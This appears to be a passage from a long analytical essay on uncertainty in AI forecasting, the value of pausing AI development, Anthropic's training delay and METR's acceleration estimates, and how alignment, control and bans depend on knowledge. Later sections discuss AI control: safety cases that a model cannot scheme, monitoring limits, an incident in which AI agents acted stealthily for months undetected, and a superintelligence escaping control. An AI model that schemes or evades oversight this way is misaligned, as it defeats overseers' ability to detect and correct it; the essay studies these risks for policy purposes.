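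Sarma and colleagues say that the range of estimates has narrowed, but the latest forecasts don't clearly support this. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the middle half covered 26 years. The institute asked for those dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which removes all the later ones. The 2023 combined forecast didn't make that assumption, and its middle 60% ran from 2031 to 2110, or 79 years. If we make the same assumption and draw a straight line between its published points, its middle half runs from roughly 2030 to 2060, or 30 years. The four-year difference is too small to mean much in such a rough comparison.

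The width of a range also depends heavily on how researchers ask the question and combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The 79-year range came from asking when machines could do every task. Asking when they could do every occupation, which sounds almost the same, gave a middle 60% from 2051 to 2843. Adamczewski's preferred method, which combines both questions and uses medians, gave 2048 to 2103.

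The wording of the question affects forecasts as much as the method does. When the survey asked researchers for the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, they typically said 20 years away. It asked other researchers for the probability at fixed dates, and they typically gave 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. That 20-year difference is larger than the shift in the survey's headline date between 2016 and 2023.

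In 2023, the middle half of Adamczewski's experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Forecasts have shown some signs of converging since then. The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked the same people, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The gap between the average expert and the average superforecaster fell from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because the superforecasters raised their ratings. We can infer little from this about disagreement within each group.

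Forecasters can also feel more certain without changing their dates much. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported only slightly shorter timelines but felt somewhat more confident because its evidence and models had improved. The increased confidence may be justified, but only outcomes can show whether it is.

### The case for broad timelines

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that people should give substantial probability to both short and long timelines. One reason is that well-informed people disagree, and nobody has good grounds for assuming that the others are wrong. Another is that individual experts are very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will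 arrive by then, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. *Broad Timelines* itself gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range from three years to 100.

When the range of forecast dates is broad, planners need to prepare for early dates as well as late ones. A government minister who hears such a range might instead plan for whichever date is most convenient. The essay compares this minister to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

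The argument from disagreement weakens as forecasters build a track record. If company leaders have forecast better than superforecasters for 18 months, their views deserve more weight than before, though not complete trust, since they profit from optimism and the period is short. A range of three to 100 years is also very hard to test, because it could be much too wide and nobody would find out for decades.

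Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that there is a strong chance nobody will know when smarter-than-human AI is coming until it is too late for the world to act. They give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They also note that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won one in July of that year. One such event proves little, since things with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, but it fits the misses that Todd found.

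The bomb's later history supports part of their claim. At the end of 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told his superiors that the first bomb should be ready around 1 August 1945. The first test took place on 16 July. The date had become predictable about seven months ahead, but only to people inside a secret project. Something similar could happen with AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that the most informative data about how much AI is speeding up AI research belong to the companies, so outsiders might learn the date too late even if insiders could forecast it well.

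### Measuring the trend

Genewein and colleagues propose research that could make forecasts better. They start from three trends. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, spending on it grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same hardware about three times as useful. Multiplied together, these give growth in "effective compute" of

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

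which they round down to tenfold a year. Small errors in the rate grow quickly. If the true figure lies somewhere between 5 and 20, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of four after one year and 1,024 after five.

Forecast dates are less sensitive to the growth rate than forecast amounts of computation are. A 100,000-fold increase would take 7.2 years at the slow rate and 3.8 at the fast one. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how much computation a given ability requires. If estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of a million, the dates differ by six years even when everyone agrees that computation grows tenfold a year.

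Better tests would help researchers connect computation with ability. Many benchmarks stop being informative within a few years because the best models all score close to the maximum. Genewein and colleagues want tests that can measure abilities beyond human level and that take little human effort to create or run. They also want to know how the abilities of groups of AI agents grow with computation, since thousands of copies working together might do things that no single copy can. Finally, they recommend tracking how much AI research AI systems do.

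This work could reduce uncertainty about the overall rate of progress, but it would do less to show whether AI can achieve a particular feat. Genewein and colleagues explain that, for many problems, we may only be able to learn how good a feasible approximate solution can be by finding one and running it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AI progress can affect what it predicts. Popper called this influence the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that led Oedipus's father to abandon him and so helped bring about what it foretold. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became an industry plan. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it.

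Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that AGI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation. The effect of these warnings is hard to judge, since the companies were also predicting AGI and had products to sell. Warnings can also lead governments to slow development down.

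Forecasts of AI progress can influence that progress, which can make forecasters look better than they are. Suppose AGI would have arrived in 2040, but a widely believed forecast of 2030 attracts enough investment to bring it forward to 2035. The forecast is then off by five years instead of ten, even though the forecaster understood AI no better.

AI also changes the trend when it speeds up AI research. METR estimated in November 2026 that this was already happening at Anthropic. Suppose some measure of ability doubles in 12 months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 6.5 years. They take ten years if the pace stays constant, and about 16 if each doubling takes 10% longer because new ideas get harder to find. After two doublings, the fastest and slowest paths are about two and a half months apart. Forecasters could easily miss that difference,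 but by the tenth doubling it exceeds nine years.

Longer records would help distinguish these paths, although the rate of acceleration may change. People may also interpret the same records differently. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. METR commissioned the survey partly because experts disagree about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. Some expect enormous economic effects once AI can automate that research, and others doubt it.

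### How to forecast under each answer

If the uncertainty is mostly reducible, forecasters should ask many questions that will resolve within a year or two, publish their ranges and score them. This process revealed Todd's two mistakes. Forecasters can then narrow their long-range forecasts as fast as their short-range record justifies.

If the uncertainty is mostly structural, better scores on short questions will do little to narrow the range of possible dates for AGI. Forecasters should then publish their whole range, or at least two points on it, as Adamczewski recommends, because a single year leaves out most of what they believe. Planners can prepare for several plausible scenarios and agree in advance which events should make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research.

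When forecasts influence the outcome, conditional forecasts are more useful. Forecasters can estimate the chance of AGI by 2035 if spending keeps growing at its present rate, and the chance if governments cap the largest training runs. A minister can act on the difference between the two estimates, but would learn much less from a single probability that averages over whatever governments might do.

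Most forecasters do not know which of these situations they are in, and their forecasts should allow for that too. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AGI needs one breakthrough or 25 small advances, with the waiting times given earlier. Their 80% range should run from about one year to eight. If they then learn that small advances are enough, the range shrinks to between 3.8 and 6.3 years. If they learn that AGI needs a breakthrough, it widens to between 0.5 and 11.5 years, even though they now know more.

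## Whether understanding can catch up, and what waiting is worth

If nobody can predict to within several years when advanced AI will arrive, one response is to slow its development and use the time to learn. How much that would help depends on whether people's understanding can ever catch up with the newest systems.

### Three generations behind

Suppose researchers need 18 months to understand a generation of AI systems, companies release a new generation every six months, and a separate team starts work on each one as soon as it appears. By the time a team finishes, three newer generations are in use. In general,

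lag in generations = time to understand a generation / time between generations

Here the lag is 18/6 = 3 generations. It stays at three indefinitely, even though each generation is understood within 18 months. With only one team, the lag would be nine generations after six years if the team took them in order, or between three and five if it always moved on to the newest.

Now suppose every company pauses for 12 months just after releasing generation 4. The old pace then resumes, so generation 5 appears six months after the pause ends.

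| Months after generation 4 | Newest generation | Newest generation understood | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 (pause ends) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 18 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 24 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The pause cuts the lag to one generation, but a year after generation 5 appears, the lag is back to three. The improvement lasts only if one of the two rates changes. If companies released a generation every 18 months from then on, the lag would stay at one. If researchers used the pause to invent a method for understanding a generation in nine months, the lag would settle at one and a half, even at the old pace of release.

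Pauses can also achieve less than the table shows. If companies keep buying hardware and improving their algorithms during the pause, the first system they release afterwards may be as advanced as if there had been no pause. In the example, they would jump from generation 4 to the equivalent of generation 7 at month 18, and the lag would immediately return to three.

A rule that ties release to understanding avoids both problems. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint system favoured by Amodei, in which a model that reached a certain level of capability could not advance or go into use without evidence of specific safety properties. If that evidence was good enough, the lag could not exceed what the rule allowed.

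### How much AI progress has accelerated

The best evidence on the time between generations comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

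If a generation means a fixed amount of progress, doubling the pace cuts the time between generations from six months to three. The lag then grows from three generations to six, unless researchers also get faster at understanding each one. At the low and high ends of METR's range, the lag would be about four and nine generations. The six-month baseline may already be too long. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, though these may differ from one another by less than a full generation.

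*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it treated the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The tests also favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. METR was more confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the current acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI itself.

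Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the problem but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic could remove this part of the public's uncertainty immediately, while outside research might take years to do so.

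METR's other report that day is a small real example of lag. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. By the time METR published that judgement on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

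### Whether AI can accelerate understanding as much

AI might help researchers understand models as much as it helps them build models. If it halved both the 18 months it takes to understand a model and the six months between generations, understanding would still lag by three generations, but researchers would understand each generation after nine months instead of 18. METR measured only how much AI helps with building, so comparing the two effects requires indirect evidence.

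Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a way to think about it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI progress comes from more computation and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two to four without faster growth in computation, algorithms have to contribute three units, or three times as much as before. (Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.)

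Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

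Tenfold labour could speed up interpretability more than the search for better algorithms if interpretability depends less on expensive experiments. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.8 in interpretability and 0.5 in algorithm search. Ten times the labour would make interpretability 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as fast. Researchers would need less than three months to understand a generation. Since a new one would arrive every three months, the lag would fall to about one generation. If AI only doubled the speed of interpretability, the lag would stay at three generations, and if AI gave no help, it would rise to six.

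There is some reason to expect a figure at the less hopeful end. AI is improving fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, and it is hard to check whether an explanation of a neural network is right. Cammarata's audit relied on modern AI tools, but it produced labels for individual neurons, which are much easier to judge than an account of what a whole model will do. The AI that assists researchers may also be a recent model that they do not yet understand.

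Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. His doubt takes into account the companies' plans to use AI in safety research, which he calls nebulous.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Late understanding is a particular problem when a technology becomes harder to change as people come to depend on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in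 the 1900s that thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from unsurfaced roads.

Regulators of AI face a dilemma over timing. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that early rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, while waiting could mean tolerating high levels of risk. Research could resolve the dilemma, but Karnofsky thinks a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. He recommends that companies meanwhile adopt rough commitments, such as adding a particular safeguard if a model shows a particular dangerous ability, and revise them often.

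Collingridge similarly argued that when people cannot predict a technology's effects, they should prefer decisions they can easily correct. This works well for rules and most products. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, but nobody can recall a model once other people have copied its weights. Revising decisions also does not protect against a first failure that is irreversible.

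The dilemma is weaker for technologies that people can learn about before they use them widely. Engineers learned a good deal about new cars from crash tests before anyone bought them. The value of waiting depends largely on whether AI developers can do something comparable by studying a model before release.

### The value of waiting

The option value of waiting is what people gain by delaying a hard-to-reverse decision until they know more. Suppose a developer believes that a new system has a 90% chance of being safe. Releasing it would be worth +100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is not, and never releasing it would be worth 0. The expected value of releasing it now is

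0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

Waiting reduces the developer's payoff by 5. If the developer would learn for certain whether the system is safe, it could release only a safe one, and waiting would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85. If the tests would instead expose half of all unsafe systems and never flag a safe one, the chance of releasing an unsafe system would be 5%, and waiting would be worth 90 − 50 − 5 = 35. If the developer would learn nothing, it would decide not to release, as before, and would have lost 5 by waiting.

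The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation with a loss of 500 instead of 1,000.

| Choice | Unsafe release costs 1,000 | Unsafe release costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −10 | +40 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and learn the truth | +85 | +85 |
| Wait and expose half of unsafe systems | +35 | +60 |
| Wait and learn nothing | −5 | +35 |

When there is nothing to learn, waiting is never the best choice. The developer should never release the system if the loss is the larger one, and should release it now if the loss is the smaller one. People who believe that an AI system's safety is unknowable can therefore argue for releasing it now or never, depending on the stakes, but they can't argue for waiting in order to learn more.

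The tests do not have to be very good to justify a delay. With a loss of 1,000, waiting beats never releasing if the tests would expose more than 15% of unsafe systems. With a loss of 500, waiting beats releasing now if the tests would expose more than 10%.

A developer who thinks the uncertainty is probably permanent may still have good reason to wait a year. Suppose the loss is 1,000 and the year will reveal either the whole truth or nothing. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of an answer is above 5/90, or about 5.6%.

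That reason gets weaker with each year that passes without an answer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the question is answerable at all, and that if it is, each year of research has a 50% chance of answering it. The chance of an answer in the first year is then 10%, which is enough to justify waiting. If no answer comes that year, the chance that the question is answerable drops to 11% and the chance of an answer in the second year is 5.6%, so the expected benefit of waiting another year only equals the expected loss. After a second year without an answer, the chance of one in the third year is about 3%, and the developer should stop waiting and abandon the system.

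The calculation covers only one system, which is a serious limitation. Suppose a 12-month pause lets researchers understand generation 4 completely. That would settle whether to use generation 4, but it would help with the decision to build generation 7 only if the findings also applied to that generation.

### Economic models of learning before adoption

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study the same choice for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many industries but may turn out to allow disastrous misuse, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Since society learns about the danger over time, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is proportional to the gain in productivity, a technology that promises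 faster growth should spread more slowly, because it could also do more damage.

Their model also shows why companies left to themselves may adopt the technology too quickly, since they do not bear all of the damage. In the earlier example, if a company bears only a tenth of the loss of 1,000, releasing the system now is worth 90 − 10 = 80 to the company but −10 to society. Waiting for tests that would expose half of unsafe systems is also worth 90 − 5 − 5 = 80 to the company, so it gains nothing by waiting, although waiting would be worth 35 to society.

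Bostrom is less willing to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the interests of people already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, in this case ordinary mortality. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of the world's population. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, as a rough guide, a year's delay would benefit people now alive only if it cut the risk of killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. The first year or two of delay might easily reduce the risk by that much, but the tenth might not.

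In Bostrom's models, the best course under many assumptions is to move quickly to a highly capable system and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. During the pause, researchers could study the real system, so they would probably learn more each month than they could have earlier from weaker systems. But the owners would also have the most to gain from pressing on at that point, which is when Collingridge would expect stopping to be hardest.

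People who give weight to future generations will accept much longer delays than this. Extinction would prevent all later lives, while a delay of a few decades would take up very little of a long future.

### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

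Anthropic then delayed a model of its own. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

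The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay is small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. The next model will start later but will probably benefit from whatever the company discovers in the meantime, like the system that jumped to generation 7 in the earlier example.

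Lifland expects more from Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. If Anthropic did this for every new model, the median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the project estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but it makes sense that a short wait repeated for every model would cause more delay than a single longer one, because it slows the cycle in which each model helps to build the next.

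In the option-value calculation, the benefit of a delay comes from what people learn or repair during it. So a six-week delay that exposed a serious fault in Anthropic's training methods would be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. The security work also helps keep later decisions reversible, because Anthropic couldn't withdraw a model or postpone its release once the weights were stolen. However, Anthropic could have moved staff and fixed flaws without delaying anything.

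Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that the delay happened. Only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when it has done enough. The article accepts that the company probably did delay something, because its October filing for investors had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Outside evaluators with employee-level access could check the dates. Without them, rivals have little reason to match a delay they cannot verify.

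### One year or fourteen

The AI Futures Project wants a far longer delay than Anthropic does. It proposes postponing superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He also says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

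Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to learn enough. Suppose each year of waiting lowers its value by 5, and we learn whether a system is safe after T years. Waiting is then worth 90 − 5T. If learning this takes two years, as Amodei hopes, waiting is worth 80. If it takes 14, until 2040, waiting is worth 20. That is still better than releasing now or never when the loss is 1,000, but when the loss is 500, releasing now is worth 40 and is better than waiting 14 years. People who agree that the uncertainty is temporary can therefore still disagree about whether to wait.

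The risk of waiting also depends on rivals. American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If one company waits two years alone, others will probably release similar systems first, and the world will face the same danger. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would take the lead. Lifland accepts that the United States cannot wait many years by itself, and concludes that it should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about negotiating a joint slowdown. If those negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing the race.

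### Reasons to wait that do not depend on learning

Delay can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything more about the AI system, because people can use the time to make its failure less harmful. Suppose a year of preparation would cut the loss from an unsafe system from 1,000 to 500, without changing how likely the system is to be unsafe. Waiting a year and then releasing it would be worth 90 − 50 − 5 = 35, compared with −10 for releasing it now and 0 for never releasing it. Even someone who thinks AI is permanently unknowable could accept this argument for waiting.

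Preparation could include fixing software that an AI system might attack, training inspectors, or deciding who has the authority to shut a system down. Governments do these things slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If a law takes three years to pass and a new generation of AI appears every six months, legislators have to write rules for systems six generations ahead of the current ones, compared with two if a generation appears every 18 months.

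Companies and governments may also need practice at stopping. Lifland gives this as one reason to welcome the 14-day wait, besides the time it gains. A company that has never held back a model would have to learn how during an emergency, when its staff might disagree about which research to stop.

All of these benefits depend on how people use the time. Amodei told companies that a slower pace would be worthwhile only if they strengthened their safeguards, and the same applies to governments. If no law changes and nobody repairs anything during a year's delay, the delay still causes a loss of 5 and an unsafe system would still do 1,000 of damage.

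## What each answer implies for alignment and control

Engineers can repair vulnerable software without understanding the AI that might attack it, but most other strategies for dealing with advanced AI require some knowledge of the AI itself. Different strategies require different knowledge, so a gap in understanding that makes one strategy fail may not affect another.

### What people must know

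| Strategy | What people must know | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Align the system's aims | That it would behave well even where misbehaving could succeed | Good and bad aims that produce the same evidence |
| Limit what it can do (control) | The most it could do if it tried, and that the limits would hold | Abilities that tests miss |
| Prove properties of a restricted design | An exact definition of the property and a correct model of the system's surroundings | Harm nobody can define, or conditions nobody modelled |
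| Make society resilient | Roughly which harms to expect, and that people could recover from them | Harm that is irreversible, or faster than the response |
| Do not build it | Which systems to forbid, and whether anyone is building one | Dangerous systems outside the definition, or hidden projects |

Alignment has to hold even on what *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls "dangerous inputs", meaning contexts in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. Developers can't safely test this directly, because a real test would expose people to the danger. But alignment also offers the largest benefit, because people could let an aligned system act freely.

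Control does not require developers to know an AI system's aims, but they do have to be right about what it can do. Similarly, a shop that keeps only £200 in the till limits its losses whether or not the cashier is honest, as long as the cashier can't open the safe.

Proofs about a system are easiest when its environment is small. Yampolskiy accepts in *On Controllability of AI* that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its code and control it fully. The board's nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, have at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. A proof about a delivery robot would cover only the streets, weather and pedestrians that its designers had modelled. A later version of the paper, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes verification specialists who think it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment such a model needs.

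Resilience requires the least knowledge of AI. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week will survive a computer failure whether an AI system, a criminal or a flood caused it. But its managers have to be right that a week is long enough, and no recovery plan helps after a disaster that kills everyone.

A company needs no knowledge of a system to decide not to build it, and in that case Yampolskiy is right that not doing things is very easy, as he told The Great Simplification. But a government that imposes a ban has to say what it forbids. Yampolskiy would forbid general superintelligence and allow narrow systems, even superhuman ones. Developers can't always predict which abilities a model will acquire in training, so a cautious ban would have to set its limit well below general superintelligence and would forbid some harmless systems.

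### Yampolskiy and Arvan

Yampolskiy and Arvan both think that nobody can ever establish that an advanced AI system is safe, but they draw different conclusions. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence. Uncertainty alone does not justify a ban, since people fly in aircraft that nobody can prove will not crash. Yampolskiy's argument also needs the premise, stated in *On Controllability of AI*, that partial safety does not exist where the potential loss is existential, such as human extinction. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, likewise argue that probabilistic confidence in safety is not enough when the stakes are this high.

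Taken literally, that premise is wrong, because a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is far better than a one-in-ten chance. Yampolskiy's stronger argument is that every security system eventually fails. If a superintelligence had a 0.1% chance of escaping control each year, it would have about a 63% chance of escaping within 1,000 years. But if people kept learning and halved the yearly risk every year, the total risk would always stay below 0.2%. Yampolskiy's argument therefore works only if the yearly risk stays high, not just above zero. It might stay high, particularly if the system keeps getting more capable, but that doesn't follow from the impossibility of perfect safety.

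Arvan argues in Scientific American that, because researchers cannot confirm that a model is aligned, society should manage AI as it manages people. Police, armies and social practices would reward good behaviour, deter bad behaviour and correct offenders. This assumes that people will remain strong enough to enforce the rules and will survive any offences AI commits. Yampolskiy rejects the first assumption. He told The Great Simplification that nobody has ever made a safe human being either, but people have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain an individual. A system far more intelligent than any group would end that balance.

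Arvan's own argument creates another difficulty for the proposal. A 10% chance of a £1,000 fine will deter a thief from thefts worth less than £100, but only if the thief minds losing money. To deter an AI system, people would have to know what it minds losing, and Arvan argues that nobody can reliably know its aims. Restraint by force does not require that knowledge, so only the policing part of the proposal survives, and policing is a form of control.

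### Policies for many futures

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that their predictions may be wrong. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and to guard against catastrophe mainly through resilience. They oppose drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

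Whether a drastic measure is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to be needed. Suppose an effective ban would avert a loss of 1,000 if advanced AI is uncontrollable, but would cost 50 in lost benefits if it is not. Resilience costs 5 in either case and would reduce the loss by 400. If p is the probability that AI is uncontrollable, the values are

ban: 1,000p − 50(1 − p)
resilience: 400p − 5

If p is below 1.25%, neither resilience nor the ban is worthwhile. Between 1.25% and about 6.9%, resilience is the better choice, and above 6.9% the ban is. Two people who agree that AI is very uncertain can therefore disagree about a ban because one puts p at 3% and the other at 30%. If the loss were extinction, resilience might not reduce it at all, in which case the ban would be better for any p above 4.8%.

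Narayanan and Kapoor have a reason to set p low and value resilience highly. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, says that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. That would give hospitals, courts and software companies time to notice new harms and adapt. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent and expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Their position therefore depends mostly on change being slow. If the same effects arrived within three years, a programme that needed ten years to strengthen institutions would fail even if it had chosen the right harms to prepare for.

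### Uncertainty as a reason to cooperate

Drexler argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that lasting uncertainty could make cooperation between rival powers more attractive, because neither could be confident of winning. Suppose winning the race is worth +100 to a state, losing is worth −300, and keeping an agreement not to race is worth +50 to each side. If both race with equal chances, each can expect −100. A state that secretly breaks the agreement has a better chance, q, of winning, and can expect

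100q − 300(1 − q)

This is more than 50 only if q is above 87.5%. As long as neither side can be that confident, both do best by keeping the agreement. Better knowledge could then be dangerous. Drexler warns that a state that believed it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones, and that confidence in winning could therefore create an existential risk.

Uncertainty can help preserve an agreement not to race, but it cannot create one. If a state racing alone would win 80% of the time, a rival that held back could expect a payoff of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 300 = −220, compared with −100 if it raced too. Mistrust alone could therefore keep both sides racing. Drexler answers that rivals will be able to verify one another's systems, and that advanced AI will produce enough wealth and defensive capacity to make cooperation worthwhile for everyone.

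That answer requires some things to be predictable. Drexler expects AI to deliver provably secure software first, then systems that let rivals inspect one another without revealing every secret, and only later a vast increase in production. Each step depends on the one before it. For example, nobody would trust an inspection system that ran on insecure software. This order seems reasonable, but it doesn't establish when each step will happen, and the inspection systems might arrive after the race has been decided.

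Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, gives a simpler reason to cooperate. No state gains if anyone builds a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. But they would first have to agree that superintelligence is uncontrollable. Uncertainty makes agreement harder in this case, because a government that thought it could control superintelligence would have a reason to race to build it.

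### Whether control escapes the problem

Control seems to avoid the problem of inferring an AI system's aims, because a limit that would hold against a hostile system would also hold against a friendly one. But designers of such a limit need an upper bound on what the system can do, and tests mostly give a lower bound. A model that solves a problem clearly has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with more time, better tools or more effort.

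Measurement error matters more as models approach the limit of what a safeguard can withstand. Suppose a safeguard holds against any system whose ability is at most 100 on some scale, and tests measure a model at 70. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the chance that the model's true ability is above 100 is about 0.1%. For a successor measured at 90, with the same safeguard and equally accurate tests, the chance is about 16%.

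*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) discusses a safety case that Google DeepMind produced for its Gemini 2.5 model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one argued that the model could not scheme (secretly work against its developers) well enough to cause severe harm inside Google. The paper points out that the argument relied partly on Google's own oversight, which a customer who bought the model would not get, and on tests that were less realistic than actual use.

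Barrett and colleagues expect that arguments from inability will stop working for the most capable models. They cite how stealthily OpenAI's agents acted in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yampolskiy says in The Great Simplification that months passed before anyone detected what the agents were doing.

Even so, abilities are easier to learn about than aims. Developers can train a model to do its best at a task and then measure the result, but they have no equivalent way to make it reveal its aims. Some limits on ability also hold for any system, such as the limit on forecasting local weather, though they are rarely tight enough to guarantee safety. Control therefore replaces a very hard question about aims with an easier one about abilities, but people have to answer the easier question again for each new model. In a fictional example by Barrett and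 colleagues, the claim that an AI coding agent was safe covered only three months, and changing the model required a new check.

### Control as a bridge

If the uncertainty is temporary, control does not have to last forever. Developers could use restricted systems now and relax the restrictions once they can check the systems' goals. Yampolskiy criticized containment on The Great Simplification podcast because it only buys time, but that is its purpose for someone who expects a science of alignment within a few years.

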